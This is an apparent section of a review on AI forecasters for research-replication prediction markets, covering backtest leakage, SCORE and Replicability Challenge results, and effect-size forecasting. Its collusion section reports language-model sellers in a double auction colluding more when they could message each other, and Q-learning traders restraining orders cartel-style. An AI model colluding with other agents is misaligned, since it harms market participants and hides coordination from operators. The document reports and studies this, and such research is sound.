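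Evidence from human markets also suggests that a few informed traders matter more than a large crowd. Galanis cites a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of real prediction markets that used the LMSR. Informed traders were a small minority, and only they earned the profits that the LMSR offers to traders with information. Markets with informed traders forecast better than markets without them.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put 20 copies of one language model into a type of laboratory asset market where people often produce bubbles. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to the asset's true value of 14, and their strategies varied less than people's did. But the traders could calculate that value from the instructions. Nobody can calculate the true value of a research claim that way, so close agreement among copies may just mean that they share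 a mistake. Both models are also old by now.

### AI agents in live markets

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best-known live test, gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026 and offered them what it called market making. Every model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its stake.

The prompt described two ways to make a profit. "Fundamental trading" meant betting on an outcome and holding the contract until the market settled. "Market-making" meant trading on price movements and getting out before settlement, which is short-term speculation. The system did not support limit orders, which wait at a stated price until someone accepts them, so none of the models could supply liquidity by posting a bid or an ask, and all of them paid for it.

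Trading was expensive for the models because spreads were often 2 to 5 cents. A model might buy at 50 cents and be able to sell only at 48. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and for most of them the average early exit lost money. Orders also often failed because there was no one to trade with. An automated market maker using a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) would have filled them, though it would have charged more for large orders.

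The losses are weak evidence about whether AI can price research claims, because between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather markets. When the same models traded on Polymarket, another prediction exchange, from 9 February, they lost only 1.1% on average in a month, although one of them made no trades. In research markets too, however, frequent trading against a spread can ruin a forecaster that has no clear advantage over the price.

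*PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which tests trading agents on historical markets, comes closer to real market making. Its sample prompt includes advice to use limit orders and get the fee terms for traders who supply liquidity. A waiting limit order is a quote that others can take, so an agent that follows this advice faces adverse selection.

### When algorithms learn to quote

Simulations test algorithmic market makers more directly. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, built pairs of them using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. The asset paid 4 or 0 with equal probability, and each client wanted to buy one unit from whichever program offered the lower price. After a million clients, the average price was 4.97, compared with a competitive price of 2.68 in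 the Glosten–Milgrom model. The programs' markup over the asset's average value of 2 was more than four times the competitive markup.

The programs learned to cover their losses to informed clients, but not to undercut each other. When both charged 5, each earned 0.30 per client on average, and either could have earned 0.59 by cutting its price to 4.90. The profit from a single client varied so much (the standard deviation at 4.90 was 1.71) that the programs could not reliably detect the difference before they stopped experimenting. They had no way to react to one another's past prices, so this was not a secret agreement. Adding more market makers brought prices down.

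In the HEC Paris research summary *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), Colliard says that trading programs that learn by trial and error might need billions of trades to learn to compete properly. Replication markets have achieved most of their improvement in accuracy within the first 69 trades on a claim, far too few for that kind of learning. A language model could instead calculate its quotes using Glosten–Milgrom reasoning, but it would still have to guess how many of its customers were informed.

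### Collusion among trading algorithms

AI traders can also learn to trade less aggressively than they would under competition. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated Q-learning traders that could observe an asset's true value. Each trader's orders moved the price towards that value, which reduced the profit left for everyone. The traders learned to limit their orders, so they earned more and the price reflected less of their information.

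Dou and colleagues identify two causes. In some markets, when prices moved too far, the traders returned to aggressive trading, which punished any trader that had deviated from the others. In noisier markets, the traders learned badly. After a few unlucky losses from a large order, they stopped placing large orders and never learned that such orders were profitable on average. All the traders in these simulations ran the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps both patterns emerge but is not essential.

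In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial commentator Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, which implies a secret agreement, when the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection to the word is fair, but the prices are less informative either way.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Q-learning traders had gone 86% of the way from competitive trading to a full cartel, yet the rival did not react and the forced deviation was profitable. In a market with less noise, the rival reacted weakly and deviating was still profitable. These results fit the bad-learning explanation much better than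 the punishment explanation.

Language models that had no training in the market rarely punished rivals either. GPT-5.5 with reasoning traded at almost exactly the competitive level. The smaller Qwen3-8B adjusted its order sizes too little for the market's depth, so it appeared very competitive in a thin market and more restrained than a cartel in a deep one. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in auctions with many buyers and sellers, where prices among language models settled at the competitive level less reliably than prices among people. An uncompetitive price is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

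Under an LMSR, agents mostly lose the motive to hold back. If two agents both put the nap claim at 0.70 but agree to stop trading at 0.60, their combined expected profit falls from 8.2 points to 6.1 when b = 100. Even a perfect cartel of agents with the same belief would maximize its expected profit by moving the price all the way to that belief.

Bad learning is harder to prevent by design. The profit on that trade averages 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 39 across claims. About 90 such claims would have to resolve before an agent's average profit was two standard errors above zero, and the pooled record of human replication markets contains only 103 findings. An agent that learned from its own profits could abandon sound trades long before then.

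Collusion is a more realistic worry if the operator replaces the LMSR with a few AI agents that set their own spreads, since they would all gain from keeping spreads wide. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An operator could block messages between agents and add more competing market makers, or keep the LMSR, which sets prices by a fixed formula and has no other market maker to collude with.

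## Why tests on past claims can flatter AI forecasters

Replications are slow, so developers usually test an AI forecaster on claims that other researchers have already retested. In this kind of test, called a backtest, the forecaster prices each claim as if the result were still unknown, and the developer can score it immediately. The test is fair only if no information about the results has reached the forecaster. Researchers call it leakage when such information does get through, and it is hard to rule out with a language model.

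Suppose a model has memorised the results of 30% of the claims in a test and answers 0.5 on the rest. It scores 0 on the memorised claims and 0.25 on the others, so its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175. That is better than the 0.22 that human traders scored on the Hong Kong replications. On new claims the same model would answer 0.5 every time and score 0.25. An operator who set trading budgets by backtest scores could end up giving the largest budget to the model that had memorised the most results.

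Partial memory distorts the test nearly as much. If the model half-remembers those results, and gives 0.75 to the claims that replicated and 0.25 to those that failed, it scores 0.194 and keeps three-quarters of the unearned advantage that full memory would give it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive the general rule. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the leak-free forecast to the true outcome, it removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. That share is 75% when w is 0.5, and still 51% when w is 0.3.

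Recalibration can also go wrong when a model partly remembers the answers. Every claim that this model priced at 0.75 replicated, so it looks too cautious in the backtest. If a developer responded by moving its forecasts further from 0.5, the model could become overconfident on new claims, whose outcomes it can't remember.

### How the answers get in

The most direct way a model can learn the result of a past test is from its training data, which may include the report of the nap replication, or a news story or dataset that gives the result.

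Later papers can also hint at a result without stating it. If sleep researchers began adding a caveat whenever they cited the nap study, a model trained on their papers could pick up the doubt. To measure how little text can improve a model's forecasts, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B. The training material included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions and was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the other's, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

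Feature-based agents don't read text, but their inputs can also leak the outcome. A citation count collected after a failed replication may partly reflect the failure. Xu and colleagues call this "feature leakage" and use "parametric leakage" for answers stored in a model's weights.

A forecaster tested on past claims may find the answer by searching the web. Developers usually limit its searches to pages dated before the forecast, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that these filters often fail. The researchers ran date-limited searches for about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, collecting roughly 100 pages per question. With Google, at least one page gave the answer for 41% of the questions, and at least one contained a strong clue for 71%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 55% and 81%.

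Some publishers had updated old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages carried a wrong date or had a sidebar linking to recent news. One timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024. The journal's page for the original nap paper could leak similarly if it lists the replication among later articles citing the paper.

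On 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. El Lahib and colleagues chose those questions because they had a leak, so the average effect on a whole test would be smaller. Leaks were more common for older questions, with later information in about 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for 2025. Many of the best-known replications are older than any of these questions.

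Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events when today's search engine selects them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, which they suspect reflects interest that began with the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2026 scores a forecaster on "Will anyone publish a failed replication of the nap study by 2035?" The answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports reveal answers more subtly, because news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers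 got more than 80% right.

Developers can leak answers themselves by adjusting a system until it does well on the test. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on 30 replications, and every prompt produces only random guesses. If the guesses are independent, each prompt gets 15 right on average, but the best one will typically get about 20 right. That is 67%, not far below the 73% that human markets achieved on the pooled findings. The effect is smaller in practice because prompts for the same model tend to give similar answers, but a developer can try far more than 20 prompts.

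### Why famous replications make the worst tests

The results of the best-known replication projects have been public for years, and researchers, journalists and bloggers have discussed them at length. Many are also available in bulk. The FORRT database, which supplies the training data for the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, documents more than 3,000 replication effects.

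Zhang and Stadie's experiment suggests that memory helps most on the hardest questions. With 64 documents per question, the model's score improved by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and by only 0.010 on the easiest. In replication research, the hard cases include famous findings that experts expected to replicate but didn't, and these also attract the most commentary. A model that has read this commentary will appear to beat human traders on the claims they got most wrong.

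A model can gain an advantage without recalling any individual result. Human traders overpriced the pooled findings by an average of 14 percentage points. A model that had learned from later reports that about half of such findings fail could avoid that bias, which alone would improve its Brier score by about 0.02 (0.14 squared). Comparing its score with the traders' is unfair because they placed their bets before those results existed, although a model can legitimately use the same knowledge to price a new claim.

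Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested four models on 14 studies that other researchers had already tried to replicate, succeeding with nine. They had the models answer as if they were participants, then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best F1 score was 0.77. They didn't ask the models for the replication results, but a model that had read about a failed replication might still produce answers that fit it. However, the small Mistral 7B did better than GPT-4o, which would be surprising if memory explained the results, though 14 studies are too few to tell whether it did.

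### Checks for memorised answers

The simplest precaution is to test a model only on results that appeared after its training cutoff. However, developers publish cutoff dates as guidance for users and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. This may have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, counting from the model's release date.

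Testing a model on papers published after its training cutoff may not rule out memorisation. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o version with an October 2023 cutoff was most accurate on papers from 2024, and treats this as evidence against memorisation. But social scientists often circulate working papers long before a journal publishes them, so the model could have read early versions of some of the 2024 papers.

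Testers often compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five did significantly better on the older of these questions, probably because models know more about the period close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers cannot distinguish this legitimate knowledge from leakage using scores alone, however many questions they use.

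Zhang and Stadie instead look for a sudden jump in the Brier score at the cutoff date, or compare the model with another that cannot have seen the answers. They found a clear jump of 0.078 for one recent model, GPT-5.5. They found none when they compared models from different companies, but those tests could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. A hypothetical model that memorised 30% of the answers gains 0.075, so the tests might well have missed it. Zhang and Stadie had 1,646 questions, about 16 times the number of findings in the pooled record of human replication markets.

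Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work well either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the accuracy gap between questions the models could have read about and questions they could not. Question difficulty may explain part of that gap, but models also differed on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. About 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

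A tester can also ask a model what it remembers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), which had AI agents reanalyse the data behind published studies, gave a model each paper's reference and main claim without the data and asked for the effect size. Answers within 0.05 of the published figure counted as possible contamination, and the main results largely held up. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test in astrophysics, found that agents gave the right answer less than 9% of the time when they could not run code. Both checks look for specific numbers from the original paper. But a model might vaguely remember that a finding later failed to replicate without being able to state any number, and that is enough to distort a test based on a replication market.

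In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study mainly about whether models make the same mistakes, Spiro (2026) flagged questions as probably leaked if three models all answered them correctly with forecasts above 95% or below 5%. Removing the flagged questions, 27.1% of 568, worsened GPT-4o's Brier score from 0.183 to 0.242, but removing only questions that the models got right was bound to worsen their scores. The human crowd's score also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100, even though the crowd had forecast before the outcomes were known. The crowd's score on the flagged questions works out at about 0.04, so many of those questions must have been easy. The flag also misses partial memory, which rarely produces such extreme forecasts.

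A cleaner option is a model trained only on text from before a certain date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses a series of such models, each with a later cutoff, to test whether language models that read central-bank statements infer what the economy will do next or remember it. Even with these models, a single year contains too few varied outcomes to tell whether a model remembers individual quarters. Replication researchers would face a similar shortage. Zhang and Stadie add that a model that predates every question would be too outdated to stand in for the one being tested.

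Search needs separate safeguards. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a search engine's date filter, a language model that discards pages whose content looks too recent, date limits on other tools, and a block on the sites that publish the outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a stored copy of the web from the right date, but they didn't test this.

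### Claims of parity with superforecasters

Several developers have used backtests to argue that AI now matches the best human forecasters. Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster on past questions from ForecastBench, a standard forecasting test. It scored 0.108, where lower is better, narrowly beating the 0.111 scored by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

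To measure leakage, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious search results, checked 502 results by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% of all results leaked later information. Before the final corrections, removing the flagged responses changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This small change is reassuring, but the flagging model missed nine of the 25 real leaks in the hand-checked sample.

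A rate per search result can also make leakage look rarer than it is. If each question drew 100 results and leaks occurred at random, a 1.65% rate would mean that 81% of questions had at least one leak. El Lahib and colleagues' headline figures look much worse partly because they count questions rather than results.

Earlier, in 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tested an AI forecaster on 177 past Metaculus questions. It scored slightly better than the human crowd (0.093 against 0.095), but only after a recalibration that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Danny Halawi then reported that the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

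People have done better than AI forecasters in live contests, where the answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. In four quarterly contests on Metaculus between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots every time, though one of the wins could have been due to chance. On ForecastBench's leaderboard in October 2025, where lower scores are better, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. Professionals still led individual bots on Metaculus in May 2026, but the bots were improving steadily, and newer models may have caught up.

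The AIA Forecaster also did well in a live test on 64 markets, scoring 0.10 against 0.111 for the market price. But the sample is too small to show which was more accurate, and no superforecasters took part. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that leakage produced the strong results in earlier backtests. Still, a funder deciding whether to rely on an AI forecaster should give far more weight to live results than to backtests.

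### Results that nobody has published

Researchers can still test forecasters quickly by using replications that are finished but unpublished. Chakravorti and colleagues did this in April 2023, when they ran their markets on 30 replications from DARPA's SCORE programme.

Those results are now public. SCORE's main replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, appeared online in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, and the Center for Open Science has posted the programme's data and code. The Center's guide to the programme describes a searchable registry of hundreds of the individual studies. A review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, points out that the public results contaminate any rerun of Chakravorti and colleagues' experiment.

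A model whose training ended before the results came out can still be tested without web access, but its score would reveal little about newer models. Replacing SCORE as a source of outcomes will be difficult. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the first two rounds of that forward-looking competition used 132 and 130 SCORE outcomes, while the third used only 41, from a separate project about health behaviour.

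Sealed forecasts are the safest option. The developer fixes the model, the prompt and any recalibration, then deposits the forecasts with a third party before anyone runs the replications, so no answers exist yet to leak or tune on. But a sealed test needs about as many results as an agent that learns from its own profits does. A well-calibrated forecaster that answers 70% or 30% on every claim would need about 84 resolved claims to show a clear advantage over always answering 50%. By the time researchers had finished that many replications, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

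## How well AI systems predict research results

In DARPA's SCORE programme, people and automated systems both forecast whether research claims would replicate, and the people did better. The programme sampled claims from 3,900 papers that 62 social and behavioural science journals published between 2009 and 2018. Two teams collected forecasts from people, and three built automated systems. Other researchers then tried to replicate findings from 164 of the papers, and 49% of them replicated by the usual significance criterion.

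### People and machines in SCORE

According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the two human methods were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. One, Replication Markets, ran paid surveys as well as SCORE's prediction markets. In the other, repliCATS, groups held structured discussions of each claim, and a formula combined their estimates.

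Typical results were lower. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) reports a median accuracy of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. The repliCATS measures ranged from 59% to 78%, and a funder would have had to pick one before seeing the results. Because the comparison used only 37 replications, the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The New York Times (2026) reported a success rate of about three-quarters for the experts across 132 replications.

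Mody and colleagues also report each method's AUC, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The median AUC for both human methods was 0.76.

The automated systems were Penn State's synthetic market, MACROSCORE from the University of Southern California, and A+ from TwoSix Technologies. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three failed to tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times that AI was picking up some signal but "would have to get a lot more accurate to use on its own."

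The systems may have done poorly partly because their designers built them to predict experts' assessments, of which SCORE had thousands, rather than replication results, which were scarce. The systems predicted these assessments only modestly well, and their errors added to the experts' own. Suppose experts' forecasts correlate with outcomes at 0.5, and a system's scores correlate with the experts' forecasts at 0.4. If the system has no other information about the outcomes, its scores will correlate with outcomes at only about 0.2. These correlations correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.79 for the experts and 0.61 for the system.

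### Why earlier results looked better

Early tests of machine prediction were much more encouraging. In *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, presented at a 2019 conference, Yang described an AI model trained on 96 replicated studies and tested on 317 others. The model reached an AUC of up to 0.78, and Yang judged it as accurate as prediction markets. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reported 70% accuracy and an AUC of 0.77.

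"Up to 0.78" is a best result, like the 78% for repliCATS, so selection explains some of the apparent drop. The kind of study probably matters more. Altmejd and colleagues used cross-validation, which means training a model on most of a dataset, testing it on the rest and repeating with different splits. All their data came from four projects that repeated experiments in psychology and economics, so every test study closely resembled the training studies. SCORE's papers also covered criminology, education, public administration and other fields, and some relied on government statistics. A model might learn from laboratory experiments that larger samples are more trustworthy, but that would help little with a study of 50,000 census records, where the doubt is whether the groups were comparable.

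SCORE also gives a more general reason to expect shortcuts to fail. Its researchers found only weak relationships between the programme's measures of credibility and repeatability. For example, reanalysing a paper's data may reproduce its results, but the effect it reports may still disappear in new data.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited anyone with an automated method, such as a language model, to estimate the probability that research claims would replicate. For each claim, teams received details of the article, the result that replicators had tested and, where available, its effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time (p = 0.006). Teams could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round, and the organisers counted only the best, which slightly inflated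 every team's score.

The last column of the table shows how much more often claims replicated in the fifth to which teams gave the highest probabilities than in the fifth to which they gave the lowest.

| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap between top and bottom fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
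| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

In Round 1 every team did better than random numbers, but none did better than answering 50% every time. A Brier score can be split into parts that show why:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that replicate, and it was close to 0.25 in every round. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the replication rates of claims given those forecasts. Discrimination is larger when claims with high forecasts replicate more often than claims with low ones. In Round 1, about half the claims replicated regardless of the probability the teams gave them. Discrimination was therefore almost zero, and forecasts further from 50% only added miscalibration.

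According to the Center for Open Science, the median AUC across models rose from 0.53 to 0.66 in Round 2, and median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Both medians are below the human figures from SCORE, which came from a different set of claims, but the best models matched or beat earlier attempts on some comparisons. About 78% of the claims in the top fifth replicated, against 33% in the bottom fifth. This gap is almost as large as the one Holzmeister and colleagues' human traders achieved, and it is large enough to be useful to a funder.

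It isn't clear what produced the improvement. The teams could train on the outcomes from Round 1, which came from the same programme as the new claims, and seven of the 15 teams were new. Better models may also have helped.

In Round 2, claims with forecasts below 0.3 still replicated more often than predicted, and those above 0.9 less often. Alur and colleagues' recalibration step, which helped on news questions, would have made these forecasts worse by pushing them even closer to 0 or 1.

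In Round 3 the claims came from the Replicability Project: Health Behavior instead of SCORE. The Center for Open Science attributes the weaker scores partly to a modest loss of discrimination, but more to poorer calibration, especially among the highest forecasts. Teams had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% and may have expected a similar rate, but only 46% of the health claims replicated. If forecasts are otherwise well calibrated, making each one 10 percentage points too high adds 0.01 to the Brier score, which is a fifth of the distance between 0.25 and the organisers' target.

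With only 41 claims, luck also affects the scores. A forecaster that answered 35% or 65% at random would score 0.27 on average, but it would beat 0.25 about one time in six and would have a better chance with three attempts. Some of the eight successful teams may have been lucky in this way, although the 32-point gap suggests that the forecasts as a whole contained some information.

The organisers are aiming for a Brier score consistently below 0.20, which the Center for Open Science considers necessary for automated prediction to be a viable answer to the shortage of reviewers. A well-calibrated forecaster that answered about 72% or 28% on every claim would score about 0.20. The human market on the Hong Kong replications missed the target with a score of 0.22.

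A simple p-value rule might be a better baseline than a constant 50%, which scores 0.25. A team that beats 0.25 but not the p-value rule has added little that a funder could not get from the paper's abstract. In the pooled record of human markets, forecasting 74% for findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less and 28% for the rest would have scored about 0.20. That score overstates the rule's accuracy, because the two rates were calculated from the same findings being scored. The rule probably does worse on SCORE's claims, since teams in Round 1 had many of the p-values and still could not beat 0.25.

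The organisers promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems. It had not appeared by early December.

### Forecasting the size of an effect

Language models have done better at a related task, predicting how large an effect a new study will find. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models study plans that researchers had registered before the results were known. Most of the studies were randomised trials. The results of the studies first became public in 2026, after the models' stated cutoffs, and the models had no web access.

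Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans alone, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. One question was how much a set of pricing treatments would raise the chance that a shop visitor bought something. Vivalt then matched the questions to reported results and converted the effects to standard deviations (SD) so they could be compared across studies. An effect of 0.1 SD shifts the average by a tenth of the usual spread between people. After screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

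GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, was eligible for the 862 questions whose results came out from May 2026 onwards. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about 39% lower than the 0.035 from predicting the average effect in the other papers. Always predicting zero gave an error of 0.040. Some of Astra's remaining error comes from noise in the studies, which no forecaster could predict. For the questions with enough information to subtract this noise, Vivalt estimates errors of 0.015 for Astra and 0.032 for predicting the average effect.

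The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain 80% of the results. The ranges from five of the six models contained between 75% and 83% of the results, while those from the older GPT-5.1 contained 65%. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

Newer models were only slightly more accurate than their recent predecessors. On the questions from May onwards, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.023, close to Astra's, while GPT-5.1 had a clearly larger error of 0.030. When Astra was given the same request again, its new forecasts had a 0.99 correlation with the first set, so averaging many runs would have improved accuracy very little.

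These results are encouraging for markets in new research because the plans described studies that nobody had yet reported on. They look better than human forecasters' results on DARPA's 22 untested hypotheses, but the two tests used different questions and measures, and no economists answered Vivalt's questions for comparison.

The sample also favoured the models, because its studies had unusually detailed plans and models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions Vivalt started with remained after matching and screening, partly because papers often do not report everything in the plan. Astra's 862 questions came from 21 papers, and results within a paper tend to be correlated. Leakage seems unlikely to explain much of the advantage, since every model still beat the simple average after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with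 those the model had forecast best.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate a representative sample of Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. They predicted the effects in each experiment by comparing the simulated answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85.

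The final version, which *Nature* published in 2026 with Ashokkumar as first author, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It found the model about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies not public before GPT-4's training cutoff. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still comparable to that of pooled experts.

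The same model systematically overestimated effect sizes, which a high correlation does not rule out. Suppose three treatments have true effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 SD, and a model predicts 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60. The correlation is perfect, but the mean squared error is 0.07, four times that of predicting zero for all three. These predictions would help someone choose the best treatment, but anyone who used them to set a study's sample size would recruit far too few participants.

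The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* offers $500,000 in prizes for forecasting the results of social science trials that are still running, so AI systems cannot have memorised the answers. The fund plans to open the tournament in December 2026, take forecasts until March 2027 and announce winners in January 2028.

### From an effect size to a replication

A forecaster can be good at predicting effect sizes but poor at predicting replications, because a small error in the effect size can make a large difference to the chance of passing a significance test. For example, a replication with 400 people in each of two groups has about a 29% chance of finding a significant effect in the right direction if the true effect is 0.10 SD, and about an 81% chance if it is 0.20 SD. That difference of 0.10 SD is about the size of Astra's average error.

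If a model's best estimate of an effect is 0.15 SD, and its uncertainty about the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.10, it should price the replication at about 0.54, which is hardly more informative than 0.50. For an effect estimated at around 0.60 SD, the same uncertainty would barely matter, because the replication would almost certainly succeed. So the value of an effect-size forecast to a trader depends on how close the effect is to the smallest one the replication can detect.

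The claims also differ. Vivalt's questions cover small effects, large effects and effects on secondary outcomes, and a model gets credit for roughly telling them apart. Replication projects mostly repeat findings that the original researchers reported as positive, so a forecaster has to work out which of these were partly luck, and the published numbers can mislead it. In SCORE, the average effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, so a model that takes published effects at face value will overprice almost every claim.

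Still, effect-size forecasts could help a replication market. A model that predicts a distribution of effect sizes can combine it with the planned sample size to get the probability that the replication succeeds, as in the example above. If the replicators changed the sample size, the model could update its forecast without rereading the paper.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Forecasts about machine-learning research can be checked sooner, since a computer can often run an experiment in hours. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to working programs for eight competition tasks, such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Five leading models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change.

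Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its R² was 0.49, meaning its predictions shared about half of their variation with the results. Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, got the direction right 69% of the time and had an R² of 0.13. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so a model's good record on one task doesn't guarantee that it will do well on others in the same field.

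Results in this experiment may have been easier to predict than those of ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would improve the score in half the cases and worsen it in the other half. The proposals were meant to be plausible, and many had the opposite of the intended effect, but a reader could probably guess the intention behind some of them. In a normal laboratory, nearly every proposal is meant to improve the result, so a reader would have fewer clues.

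Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimated large changes. When a change moved the score by 2 SD, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. Any imperfect forecaster should do this, because the largest results are partly due to factors it could not foresee. A trader instead needs to know how large the actual change is, on average, when a model predicts 1 SD. With a linear fit, this is R² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8 SD, and for the other four models it is between 0.6 and 0.75. By this measure, all five models predicted changes that were too large, as GPT-4 did with the survey experiments, so a trader relying on them should shrink their predictions.

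Models can also forecast from early results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 682 real training runs, in which a machine-learning model gradually improves. They showed 11 language models the first fifth of each run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect.

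On smooth curves, the best language model scored 0.66, slightly above the 0.62 of a curve-fitting program that had no information about the experiment. On the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. Knowledge of how training works apparently helps when the curve alone is hard to read. Adding the records of related runs cut the error on smooth curves by 39%. This is consistent with the improvement in the Challenge once teams had earlier outcomes from the same programme.

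However, no method could reliably identify the runs that would eventually fail, even though the forecasters already had a fifth of the results. Of all the tasks in the study, this one is the most similar to pricing a replication.

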